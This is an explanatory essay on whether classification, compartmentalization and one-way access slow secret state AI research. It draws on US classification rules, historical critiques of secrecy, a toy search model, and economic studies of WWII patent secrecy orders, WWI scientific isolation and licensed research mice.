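# Do classification and compartmentalization slow secret AI research?

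## What do classification and compartmentalization change about how research is done?

A government classifies information by legally marking it as secret, which limits access to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. Compartmentalization divides a secret project into parts so that each person learns only what they need for their own task. Both are fairly new to science. Before 1940 the United States put almost no restrictions on scientific exchange, according to Arvin Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter of a manual for people who classify documents at the US Department of Energy. The Second World War changed that, and much defense research stayed secret afterwards. People have argued ever since about how much harm the secrecy does.

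Some AI work is now classified. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had agreed to put their most capable models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon also plans to let companies train models on classified data, which models could until then read but not learn from, according to The Decoder. In June the presidential order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. All of these arrangements start from models that companies built outside classified programmes. The harder case is a secret programme that tries to do frontier AI research itself. A secret programme here means a state research effort whose results, and often whose existence, are classified.

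### The American rules

Presidents, rather than Congress, write most American classification rules, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). The main exception she gives is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. The basic text is Executive Order 13526 of December 2009, which the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces. The order lets an official classify information only if the government owns or controls it, it fits one of eight categories, and the official can describe the damage that disclosure could do. One category is scientific and technological matters relating to national security. Expected "damage" makes a document Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret.

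The order also bars officials from classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security. This rule probably does little to keep AI research unclassified, because a better way of training a model can be both basic research and a military asset.

Two lesser-known classification rules matter a lot for machine learning. First, officials may classify a collection of individually harmless items, such as a training dataset, if the collection reveals something that the items do not. Second, anyone who restates classified information, or generates it in a new form, must carry the original marking over to the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it accounts for nearly all classification decisions. Harper gives 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones for 2017, the last year with government-wide figures. A model trained on secret reports can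 restate them, so it presumably inherits their marking and the rules about who may access it.

Classification markings last a long time for a field in which ChatGPT is only four years old. If the official who classifies the information cannot name an earlier date for declassifying it, the default is ten years.

A person needs more than a clearance to read classified information. An agency must find the person eligible (this is the clearance, and waiting for it is a separate delay), and the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The order defines need to know as a determination that somebody requires specific information to do authorized government work. For unusually sensitive work, a few senior officials can set up a special access program, which adds safeguards beyond the normal ones for its classification level and limits access to a small number of people.

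Some intelligence material carries a further label, sensitive compartmented information. A directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), allows staff to process, store, use or discuss this material only in an accredited secure room, or SCIF. A researcher who has an idea involving the material on the way home must therefore wait until the next morning to discuss it.

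The government also keeps classified computers separate, on networks such as SIPRNet and JWICS that run apart from the public internet. Engineers often call the protected side the "high side" and the internet-connected side the "low side". On a fully isolated, or air-gapped, network, software cannot update itself over the internet, so administrators must download each update elsewhere and install it by hand, according to the trade publisher TechTarget. Code libraries and datasets that an AI researcher on the low side would download in seconds must also be brought in by hand.

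### External and internal secrecy

In *Secret Innovation*, the political scientists Joseph and Poznansky (2024) distinguish external secrecy, which hides a programme's work from outsiders, from internal secrecy, which hides the work of one part of the programme from another. Compartmentalization is the main form of internal secrecy.

Why would an organization hide things from its own staff? Joseph and Poznansky give two reasons. A foreign service may have planted somebody inside, and a spy who knows one compartment can betray only one compartment. Leakers, too, have released huge sets of documents without understanding all the harm they could do, and they can only release what they can reach. So an agency that wants to keep outsiders out tends to end up restricting insiders as well. (Joseph and Poznansky also build a formal model in which internal secrecy helps risky ideas survive, so they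 do not regard it as pure cost.)

External secrecy cuts researchers off from specialists elsewhere in the world, while internal secrecy cuts them off from colleagues in their own organization. Quist describes a scientist who cannot fully discuss a problem with someone in another group of the same organization, although both hold the same clearance, because the colleague has no need to know. A director can loosen internal secrecy by letting cleared staff talk to each other while keeping external secrecy in place, but more information would be lost if one of them turned out to be a spy.

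AI makes internal secrecy harder to maintain. Need-to-know rules depend on information sitting in documents, so that a guard can check each reader against each document, but training blends many documents into one set of numbers. Fortune (2026) describes companies that want to use language models on confidential data but worry that training will expose information to people who shouldn't see it. If a Pentagon model learned from ten compartments and then answered questions from an analyst with access to one, it would have to reliably withhold what it learned from the other nine. Otherwise, the programme would have to train separate models, each on less data.

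### One-way access

A secret programme can read the open literature, which here means the papers, code, datasets, model weights and benchmarks (standard tests) that anyone can obtain. It cannot contribute to that literature, or discuss its own work with outsiders. This position is one-way access. Quite a lot crosses the wall inward:

- everything in the open literature, once someone has copied it onto the isolated network
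- commercial models, under contracts like those of the eight companies
- new employees, with the know-how from their last job

Without a formal release, these things cannot cross outward:

- the programme's results, including its failures
- classified data, and models that have learned from it
- scores from classified tests
- any question that would give away what the programme is working on

A researcher from a secret programme can listen at a conference, but much of the useful talk in a technical field is an exchange. Quist cites the innovation scholar Eric von Hippel, who described how engineers at rival firms help each other with technical problems. They share know-how that is not crucial to their own firm and expect help in return some day. A cleared researcher has little to offer in return and has to be careful even about what to ask.

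Still, a programme can learn a lot by reading. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists ways a lagging AI company can learn from the leaders. It can read their publications, hear rumors, train on text that their models produce, or study how those models behave. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. None of these requires the follower to publish anything, though rumors tend to reach people who talk themselves.

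### How a company makes a frontier model

Knowing how AI models are built helps show where secrecy affects research. Companies currently make frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the method, called deep learning. A model is a network of simple processing nodes arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between nodes is called a weight. Engineers train the model on examples instead of writing rules for it to follow. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that it does better. With enough text, the model learns patterns of grammar, fact and style that it can apply to new material.

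An AI developer first gathers and cleans enormous quantities of data, then uses thousands of specialized chips for a long initial training run. Next, in post-training, the developer shapes the raw model into one that follows instructions and works through problems in steps. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting the model compute for longer before it answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

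Most of the research money, however, goes to work other than the training run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that were never released. These figures are rough. The MiniMax share depends on a guess about one family of video models, and drops to about 12% without that family. The figures also measure dollars rather than calculations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a big run does. But the pattern appears in companies of very different sizes and locations, so it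 is fairly believable that frontier research is mostly a search for what works.

Developers test a trained model before releasing it, but the scores do not reliably predict how useful it will be in real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap. Developers therefore learn a lot from users, who try things no tester thought of and complain when those things don't work. A commercial model may have hundreds of millions of users, while a model on a classified network has only the people with clearance to log on.

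Secrecy affects some of these steps more than others. A training run needs chips, electricity and a recipe, and in principle it can go ahead in a sealed building. Secrecy has a larger effect on the search for the recipe, which goes faster when a team knows what others have already tried, and a larger effect still on user feedback.

### Three meanings of "slow"

Arguments about whether secrecy slows research often go in circles because people mean different things by "slow".

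Secrecy can make a team slower than it would be if it worked in the open. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, told a Senate committee in 1946 that scientists do a better job the more they know about their own and related fields, and that security was perhaps in some instances reducing their ability to do their best work (quoted in Quist). He thought security justified this loss. The size of the loss can only be estimated, because the same team never did the work in the open.

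A programme can also be slow relative to its open rivals. Their progress can be compared once the secrets come out, but differences in money, talent and head starts make it hard to isolate the effect of secrecy. Secrecy can also help a programme compete by slowing its rivals. Quist gives the example of graphite, a form of carbon that can be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's properties wrongly during the war and gave up on it. American scientists measured them correctly, kept the result out of the journals, and built their first reactors with graphite.

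A programme can also be slow to put a result to use. Joseph and Poznansky count an innovation as complete only when someone has turned the idea into a working product and deployed it in the field. By that standard, waiting a year for permission to run a model on the right network delays the innovation by a year.

Whether secrecy has slowed a team depends on what it is compared with, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a team would need 24 months to build a certain system in the open, but secrecy stretches that to 30. An open rival with less money needs 36. Secrecy has delayed the team by six months, but it still finishes six months before the rival. If the secret system then needs nine months of approval before use, while the rival releases its system at once, the rival's users get theirs three months earlier.

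People who complain that secrecy slowed research are often describing a country that was ahead. Quist quotes a 1946 report on the American wartime research effort, which concluded that secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage." That is a serious charge, but it implies that the United States had a lead.

One view is that secrecy greatly slows AI research, because research depends on criticism and exchange, and a team without them repeats other people's work and follows dead ends for too long. Another is that secrecy is a modest handicap, which a rich government can overcome with money and talent. People who hold this view often cite the Manhattan Project, which was highly compartmentalized and still built the bomb. The newest view is that secrecy matters less than it used to, because leading AI companies are secretive too. They have good reasons to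 keep their best methods to themselves, and the more they do so, the less a secret programme loses by working in isolation.

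## Why would secrecy slow research?

The argument that secrecy slows research comes mostly from people who were trying to explain why open science works. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton listed four rules that scientists expect each other to follow. One is that findings belong to everybody. Each discovery rests on other people's earlier work, so the discoverer owns only the credit for it, and can get that credit only by publishing. Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of this rule. His example of someone who broke it is Henry Cavendish, a scientist who kept important discoveries to himself. People admired his genius but thought his silence a bit selfish.

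Scientists do not always follow Merton's rule that they should share their findings. In *Counter Norms*, a university lecture, Mallick describes the opposite norm, under which scientists protect their newest findings so that nobody beats them to a paper or a patent. This secrecy usually ends when the paper comes out, since nobody can get credit for a result that no one has heard of, but a classified result can stay hidden for decades.

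Merton explains why scientists share their results. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, pointed out in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists choose their next problem in light of what others have just published. People who shell peas together would shell just as many in separate rooms, but scientists who were all completely isolated would each work through the problems they already knew about and then run out of good ones.

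Polanyi compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish quickly. If each helper takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, they get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. If each helper gets a full copy of the puzzle, the group does little better than its best member would alone. But if they all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, then whenever one helper places a piece, the others can see what they can do next.

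Polanyi thought a boss could not replace this, because a group under central direction can only do what one person at the center can think of. That is a problem for a compartmentalized programme, where the director may be the only person who sees the whole puzzle. Polanyi surely overstated his case when he wrote that central direction would bring science virtually to a standstill, since plenty of directed projects have produced good science. He was not looking for a middle position, because he was arguing against British proposals to plan research for social ends, partly on the Soviet model.

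### What official critics said

Some of the harshest American criticism of secrecy came from people who had run secret programmes. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Pentagon could profitably classify perhaps 90 percent less scientific and technical information. The physicist Frederick Seitz led the group, which included Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb.

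The task force reasoned that secrets do not last. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for anything vital. But classification hinders American researchers from the first day. So the task force wanted to leave research and most early development open, and to concentrate secrecy on detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques.

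As evidence, the Defense Science Board pointed out that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released its wartime results in 1946. Research on civilian nuclear reactors also sped up after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. These fields were growing for other reasons too, so the examples don't show how much of the progress came from openness, and they are weaker evidence than the task force's own judgment.

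The next big official critique came from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. In the *Chairman's Foreword* to its report, Moynihan described secrecy as a kind of regulation that controls what citizens may know rather than how they behave. He compared free information to a free market, and thought the Soviet Union declined partly because its officials rarely knew what was going on. He also quoted a 1957 commission's warning that overclassification slows science and deprives the country of lead time.

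Thomas Blanton, who directed the National Security Archive, a group that campaigns for declassification, told Congress that harm to science was a central theme of the commission's report (Blanton (2016), in *Testimony of Thomas Blanton*). But Moynihan's foreword is mostly about government decisions, so it is better evidence that secrecy leaves officials badly informed than that it slows laboratory research.

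These critics tend to combine several complaints that are better considered separately. External and internal secrecy cause different problems, and a programme can solve some of them just by reading what outsiders publish.

### Duplicated work

People who cannot see each other's results repeat each other's work. External secrecy causes this duplication between a programme and the outside world, and internal secrecy causes it between compartments. As Quist notes in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, the people repeating work could have been solving new problems.

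A simple example illustrates the size of the loss. Suppose exactly one of 100 possible approaches to a problem works, and nobody knows which. Ten teams each test one approach a month, and every test shows clearly whether the approach works.

If the teams share results and never repeat a test, they try ten new approaches a month. Success is equally likely in each of the first ten months, so it takes 5.5 months on average.

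Now suppose each team works alone, in its own random order. The chance that a particular team has not succeeded after *t* months is 1 − *t*/100, so the chance that all ten have failed is (1 − *t*/100)^10. Adding this up for every *t* from 0 to 99 gives an average wait of about 9.6 months until the first team succeeds, so isolation makes the search about 75 percent longer. The other teams don't hear about that success, and an isolated team needs 50.5 months on average to find the answer itself.

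The result depends a lot on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Average months to first success, sharing | Average months to first success, each team alone |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| A failure also tells a team about similar approaches | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Every team tries the approaches in the same order when alone | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| One big team runs nine of the ten monthly tests, and one small team runs the tenth | 5.5 | 5.9 |

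The 1.9 and 3.9 come from sorting the approaches into ten families of ten, and assuming that testing any one approach shows whether the right answer is in its family. Teams that share can test one approach from each family in the first month, and the rest of the right family in the second. Isolated teams also benefit, but they now take twice as long as teams that share.

The 50.5 figure applies when all the teams have the same hunches, perhaps because their members studied in the same departments. The isolated teams then work down the list in the same order and at the same pace, so ten teams are no faster than one. Real teams presumably fall somewhere between this case and the one where each team searches in random order.

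When one team has nearly all the talent, isolation delays its work by only a week or two, because there are few outside experts for it to lose contact with. Quist makes a similar point about the Manhattan Project, which included most of the top nuclear physicists and chemists in the Allied countries.

A director who sees every compartment can also prevent duplication without letting the teams talk. If the director gives each team its own ten approaches, the average wait in the basic example drops back to 5.5 months. This works only because the example has a fixed list of approaches, and testing one doesn't change which others are worth trying. In real research, the director would have to keep revising the list. That seems to be hard in practice, since an American panel that Quist quotes found "duplication of effort despite central planning" in Soviet science.

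### The reply from one-way access

The standard reply is that a secret programme can still read what others publish. Suppose that, in the example, nine teams publish everything, including their failures, while the tenth is secret. The secret team reads their results and skips whatever they have ruled out. On average it has the answer after 5.8 months, only about a week later than if all ten had shared. Secrecy delays the open teams more, to 6.1 months, because they cannot see the secret team's tests and sometimes repeat them.

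A country that can learn from its rivals without sharing its own research has an advantage, at least for a while. Seitz himself had worried about this asymmetry. After an international conference on atomic energy in 1955, he and the physicist Eugene Wigner warned that the United States would find it very hard to stay ahead if the Soviets learned everything Americans knew and gave nothing back (quoted in Quist).

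But the reply holds only if outsiders are studying the same problem and publishing what they find. Otherwise, the secret team searches alone, and its average wait rises from 5.8 months to 50.5.

To benefit from open work, insiders also have to take it seriously. Moynihan tells of a 1960 survey that found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro among Cubans. The results were public, and American agencies received them. The next year the United States went ahead with the Bay of Pigs invasion, which was supposed to set off a popular revolt against Castro but did not. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention if the survey had been classified. This is one anecdote from politics, and researchers who had just arrived from open AI work would be less likely to ignore public research, though people who had spent twenty years in secret programs might.

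Reading published research spares a secret programme much of the duplicated work and some of the missed chances to combine ideas, but it does little about uncaught errors, lost tacit knowledge, weak recruiting or paperwork.

### Missed combinations of ideas

New ideas often come from combining things that different people know. Quist mentions the use of X-rays to treat cancer, which applied a discovery from one field to another. Internal secrecy prevents such combinations inside a programme. A hundred researchers who can all talk to each other form 4,950 possible pairs. If a security officer splits them into ten compartments of ten, only 450 pairs can still talk. Most of the lost pairs would have had nothing useful to say to each other, but a need-to-know rule requires somebody to decide in advance who should talk, when nobody yet knows which conversations would be useful.

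External secrecy also cuts a project off from outside experts. The Defense Science Board worried that special access programs left too few good minds on a problem. It thought the Second World War had been different because most of the best scientists and engineers were doing secret work full time, so even a restricted project could find a good mix of people. By 1970, many of the best technologists had little or no connection to military research.

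One-way access solves about half of this problem. An insider may notice that a published method would solve a secret problem, but an outsider who has the right method cannot offer it without knowing that the problem exists.

### Errors that nobody catches

Any expert in the world can check published research. Merton thought this scrutiny explained why fraud was so rare in science, since he saw no evidence that scientists were unusually honest. A classified report has few readers, and Quist points out that perhaps none of them knows the field well enough to find the mistakes. His example is the British navy, which kept both the candidates and the selection secret when it chose a system for aiming its ships' guns in 1912 and 1913. Largely because of this secrecy, it picked the worse system, and it suffered for that choice at the Battle of Jutland.

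Secrecy toward outsiders causes most of this damage, but secrecy within a project adds to it. Polanyi observed that each scientist can judge only a small part of science, including the fields next to their own, and that these overlaps maintain standards across all of science. Compartmentalization removes the overlaps, so a colleague who would have spotted a mistake may never see the report.

Secrecy also affects how people settle arguments. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay that insiders who disagree about a secret project cannot easily call on outside experts, so the people with the most power tend to win. He thought this mattered most for ambitious projects, which usually need several changes of direction. *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness*, a commentary on the essay, raises the objection that private companies also develop products in secret and don't seem to fail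 in this way. One answer is that customers and competitors eventually expose a company's errors, while a secret programme may have only one customer and no known competitor.

AI research is partly protected from undetected errors because a bad idea often leads to a bad test score. Test scores are better at revealing errors in a model than errors in the test itself. Researchers who can read outside papers but can't share their own get no help with either kind of error, because outsiders can't review their work.

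### Lost tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by working together and find hard to write down, such as how to tell early that an experiment is going wrong. Studies that Quist cites found that the best way to pass on the details of a technique is to meet in person, for example to demonstrate equipment. In open laboratories, these details often spread through a "gatekeeper", a well-connected person who talks to outsiders and explains the outsiders' work to colleagues. Quist found no sign of gatekeepers in classified fields, where most information travels in written reports.

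External secrecy cuts off the gatekeeper's outside contacts, and internal secrecy stops the gatekeeper from sharing information with colleagues in other compartments. A programme can make up for the lost contacts for a time by hiring from outside, but the new hires' knowledge starts to go out of date. That may not matter much in a slow field, but a technique for training AI models can be outdated within a year.

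Tacit knowledge also complicates the Defense Science Board's advice to leave research open and protect manufacturing techniques. A rival would most like to copy the techniques closest to production, but these are also largely tacit, so people inside the programme have the most trouble passing them on under need-to-know rules.

### Weaker recruiting

If credit is the only thing scientists own, and they can get it only by publishing, then a job where external secrecy prevents publication is less rewarding than it seems. In 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission complained that it had trouble staffing its projects because many scientists expected to do only classified work there, and so to publish little (quoted in Quist). The Defense Science Board reported the same problem in 1970. One member predicted that American weapons research would become "little better than mediocre" if the trend continued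 for another decade.

The 1970 complaint came during the Vietnam War, when many academics did not want to work with the Pentagon for reasons unrelated to publishing. Secret work can also attract scientists. In the 1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, argued that its best weapons scientists would leave if they could no longer test nuclear weapons, which suggests that some worked there for experiments they could do nowhere else. A secret AI programme with far more chips than any company has might attract researchers in the same way.

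Those who do join may also lose some motivation over time, because they can't earn the respect of peers who never see their work. Standards can slip for the same reason. One-way access may make this worse, since researchers inside can read about their old colleagues' successes but can't share their own.

### Administrative burden

Both external and internal secrecy require people to mark, store, track and guard information. *Secrecy Conceals Some Classification Costs* (Aftergood, 2009) reports an official estimate that the US government and its contractors spent $9.85 billion protecting classified information in 2008. The estimate excluded the main intelligence agencies, which had classified theirs. Blanton put the annual cost at more than $16 billion by 2016.

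These totals cover every kind of secret, from war plans to diplomatic cables, so they are of little use for judging research. Quist mentions an estimate that security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project, but he warns that nobody has measured the indirect costs well. These costs include secure rooms and telephones, training, and lost working hours, which money cannot recover.

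Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, complained that the government had overreacted to alleged security breaches by imposing new restrictions that made the laboratories less effective (quoted in Blanton). One-way access also adds work, because staff have to bring in outside papers and code by hand.

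## What do measured studies of secrecy find?

Economists study secrecy through natural experiments, because nobody can classify government projects at random and compare the results. They look for events, such as a war or a new contract, that cut some researchers off from information but not other, similar researchers. Most of the good studies find that restricting information reduces later work by between 15 and 40 percent. But they measure different things, and some of the restrictions were fees and licences rather than secrecy.

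### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defense. The office then stopped examining the application, so the inventor got no patent. The inventor also could not appeal the order or describe the invention to anyone without permission. From 1941, breaking an order could mean two years in prison. The economist Gross (2022) traced what happened to these inventions in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*.

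The office had issued 11,182 orders by June 1945, on roughly one in 25 of the applications filed during the war. Some fields were hit much harder. In the peak year, orders covered 61 percent of the radar patents and 71 percent of the cryptography patents in Gross's data. Then the war ended, and the office cancelled nearly all the orders on a single day, November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions. (Gross leaves out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret.)

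Reviewers picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with public ones would be misleading. Patents under secrecy orders eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. A citation is a reference in a later patent to an earlier, closely related one. Patent examiners added most citations at the time, so a citation does not prove that the later inventor had read the earlier patent. Citations are still a reasonable measure of follow-on invention, meaning later work that builds on an earlier result.

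Gross uses filing dates to address the selection problem. Most secrecy orders ended on the same day, so a patent application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in the spring of 1945 stayed secret for a few months. If secrecy reduces follow-on invention, the early secret patents should have led to less of it than the late ones. Gross compares each year's secret patents with patents from the same technical class and year that reviewers considered for secrecy but did not order secret. The results differ sharply between firms that had contracts with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of America's wartime research, and everyone else.

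| Year filed | Extra years before the patent was granted | Difference in the chance of any later citation, non-contractors (percentage points) | Same difference, contractors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | −6.5 | +4.8 |
| 1941 | 2.3 | −3.9 | −0.2 |
| 1942 | 1.3 | −1.7 | +3.2 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +2.1 | +0.8 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +6.4 | +3.2 |

Among non-contractors, the early secret patents were less likely than their peers to be cited by later patents, while the late ones were more likely. The late ones presumably did better because they were more important inventions to begin with and a few months of secrecy hardly held them back. The swing from 1940 to 1945 is about 13 percentage points, or about 15 percent of the group's overall rate, since 86 percent of its patents were cited at least once. Single-year figures are noisy, but the overall swing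 is statistically solid.

Gross finds little sign that the swing arose because reviewers, who were new to the job in 1940, sealed duller inventions at first. The share of reviewed applications that they sealed rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, which suggests that standards loosened, if anything, and looser standards would hide the effect rather than create it. Patents that reviewers considered but left public show no such swing. Firms' citations to their own earlier patents don't show it either, as expected, since a secrecy order doesn't hide an invention from the firm that made it.

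A more awkward problem is that the Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947, so the citation data miss follow-on work from the war years. As a check, Gross counted how many later patent titles used words that had first appeared in a title during the war. Words from early secret patents spread less than words from late ones, which matches the citation results. But fewer than 100 of these words came from secret patents, so this is supporting evidence at best.

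The size of the loss depends on how one measures it. The secret patents of 1945 received about 1.65 times as many total citations as those of 1940. But nearly all of the effect was on whether a patent got its first or second citation. Long secrecy made that less likely and had no detectable effect on a patent's chance of getting many citations. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), an earlier version of the work, does not call the effect large or small. Losing patents that would have had only one or two citations may not matter much, or it may matter a lot, because in those cases secrecy determines whether anybody builds on an idea at all.

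The loss also seems to have been temporary. Patents with short secrecy were more likely than patents with long secrecy to get citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but the gap fades for inventions filed after that. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on work. Inventors still built on the secret ideas, but they started late. A delay of that length would be a serious setback in a field that moves as fast as AI.

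The types of technology with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so whole fields did not visibly stall. They might have grown faster without the orders, but Gross has no clean comparison group to test this.

### Firms that changed direction

Secrecy orders also changed what firms worked on. Gross measured the share of each firm's wartime patent applications in a field that were sealed by the office, and checked whether the firm filed any patents in that field after the war. Among non-contractors, after allowing for pre-war records, a firm whose applications were all sealed was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in the field in the late 1940s than a firm with almost none sealed. The gap was still about 26 points in the late 1950s, years after the orders had ended. Small firms reacted the most.

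Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks research really fell, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up mainly among large firms. Either way, the result applies less to state laboratories than it seems to. A secrecy order stopped a firm from talking about its invention and also took away the patent that would have let the firm profit from it. A government laboratory doesn't depend on patents for income, so it has no such reason to leave a field. The result matters more for private companies that a government might order to keep their discoveries secret.

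Secrecy orders also kept inventions off the market. Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for several hundred chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with almost none of those from secret patents. By 1949 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Du Pont may have held back its own products, licensed fewer inventions from others, or described things in vaguer words, and one company's catalogues aren't enough to tell which. The military may also have been using some of these chemicals all along.

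The patent orders seem to have kept inventions secret. Gross searched millions of scanned books for the new words from secret patents, such as "radar", and found that authors rarely used them until 1945, when their use jumped. Other security rules were also in force, so this result can't be attributed to the patent orders alone.

### Why did contractors escape the loss?

The most useful finding for a secret AI programme is that contractors' secret patents show no detectable loss of later citations, however long they stayed secret (right-hand column of the table). The estimated swing for contractors from 1940 to 1945 is minus 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a 13-point swing like the non-contractors' is very unlikely. Gross also tested the difference between the two groups directly and found it statistically significant.

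One explanation is that contractors could still share secret inventions with approved people. Letters and memos from the wartime research office describe how a contractor could ask permission to disclose a secret invention, especially to military suppliers. The applicant had to state the purpose and vouch for the people who would be told. Some industries had broader arrangements. At a meeting in August 1945, an official from the Petroleum Administration for War said that strict secrecy orders "would have hampered the petroleum industry enormously", so the industry had worked out general permits for exchanging information (Gross quotes the minutes). Makers of synthetic rubber had a similar pool. If this explanation is right, keeping inventions secret from outsiders did little harm to follow-on work where contractors could share them fairly freely.

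The other explanation is that the government paid contractors to work on radar or explosives whether or not they could sell anything to the public. It also paid other contractors to work on related problems, and later patents on those problems would cite the earlier ones even if nobody had shared anything early. The evidence on firms changing direction fits this explanation well, since contractors did not detectably leave the fields in which they received orders.

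Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Having a customer explains why a contractor stayed in its field, but non-contractors lost citations from other firms, and a customer prevents that loss only if it is also paying those firms. Sharing explains the difference in citations more directly, because an engineer at another company who learned of an invention in 1943 could be building on it by 1947. However, Gross has no data on which contractors asked for permission to share or received it. Contractors may also have been bigger or better connected than other firms, and large firms generally suffered less from the orders.

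Both explanations are probably partly right. Separating them would take a comparison between contractors who had permission to share and contractors who did not. A state AI programme can have both advantages, because it has a government customer by definition and its director can loosen internal secrecy. The contractors are therefore a better guide to such a programme than the non-contractors, and their record is fairly encouraging. But as the Defense Science Board noticed, most of the best people in wartime were already doing secret work. A small programme would gain less from the same permissive rules.

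### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Gross mostly measures how keeping an invention secret affects outsiders. Economists have used the First World War to study how being cut off from the outside world affects researchers. The main study is *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018).

Science was very international before 1914, but the First World War split it into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Stamps in the Harvard library show that a leading German chemistry journal used to arrive 26 days after publication, but took about 500 days by 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926, and kept them out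 of most conferences in the first years after the war.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether knowledge stopped flowing by looking at the references in about 35,000 papers from leading journals. They counted references to research from the previous five years and sorted them by whether the research came from the author's own country, a friendly country or the enemy camp. After 1914, the share going to the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to the share going to home research. Scientists apparently didn't know about the enemy's new work. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism, they should have dropped older enemy papers too, but citations to pre-war research did not fall in the same way.

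The economists then compared scientists who had relied on the best research from the enemy camp with those who had relied on the best from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied on foreign work much more than American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

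A world war disrupts science in many ways, which could bias the comparison. The result holds when the economists allow for separate trends in each field within each camp, and when they leave out chemists, who did the most weapons work. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research were no more likely to die in the war than others.

Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. More productive scientists also lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as less productive ones, though they had more papers to lose. This is evidence against the idea that a secret programme can make up for isolation just by hiring excellent people, since they seem to make the most use of outside work.

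A programme with one-way access is still much better off than the biochemists were, because it gets new papers promptly. The biochemists lost prompt access to journals, conferences and friendly letters at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the 30 percent came from losing reading and how much from losing conversation. Their situation is closer to that of a programme whose best outside sources stop publishing, as many AI companies are increasingly doing.

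### Mice and genes behind a paywall

Two studies from genetics cover information that was restricted but not secret. They are useful because they allow cleaner comparisons than any wartime case does.

In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice. One of them, Cre-lox, lets researchers switch a gene on only in particular types of cell, as Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues explain. Academics who wanted the mice needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

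Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used the agreements to measure the effect of openness. They linked each type of mouse to a scientific paper and tracked how often later papers cited that paper before and after the change. To avoid counting a general boom in mouse research as an effect, they compared the result with the trend for engineered mice that the agreements did not cover. The economist Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, reports that in an early version of the study, citations for the newly opened mice rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to the others.

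According to lecture slides from the Collège de France, the growth came from authors and institutions that had not cited the original mouse paper before, and from papers with new keywords or in new journals. Opening access seems to have brought in people with different ideas, rather than just helping existing specialists work faster. Who wrote the extra papers matters more here than how many there were, because need-to-know rules tend to keep such people out.

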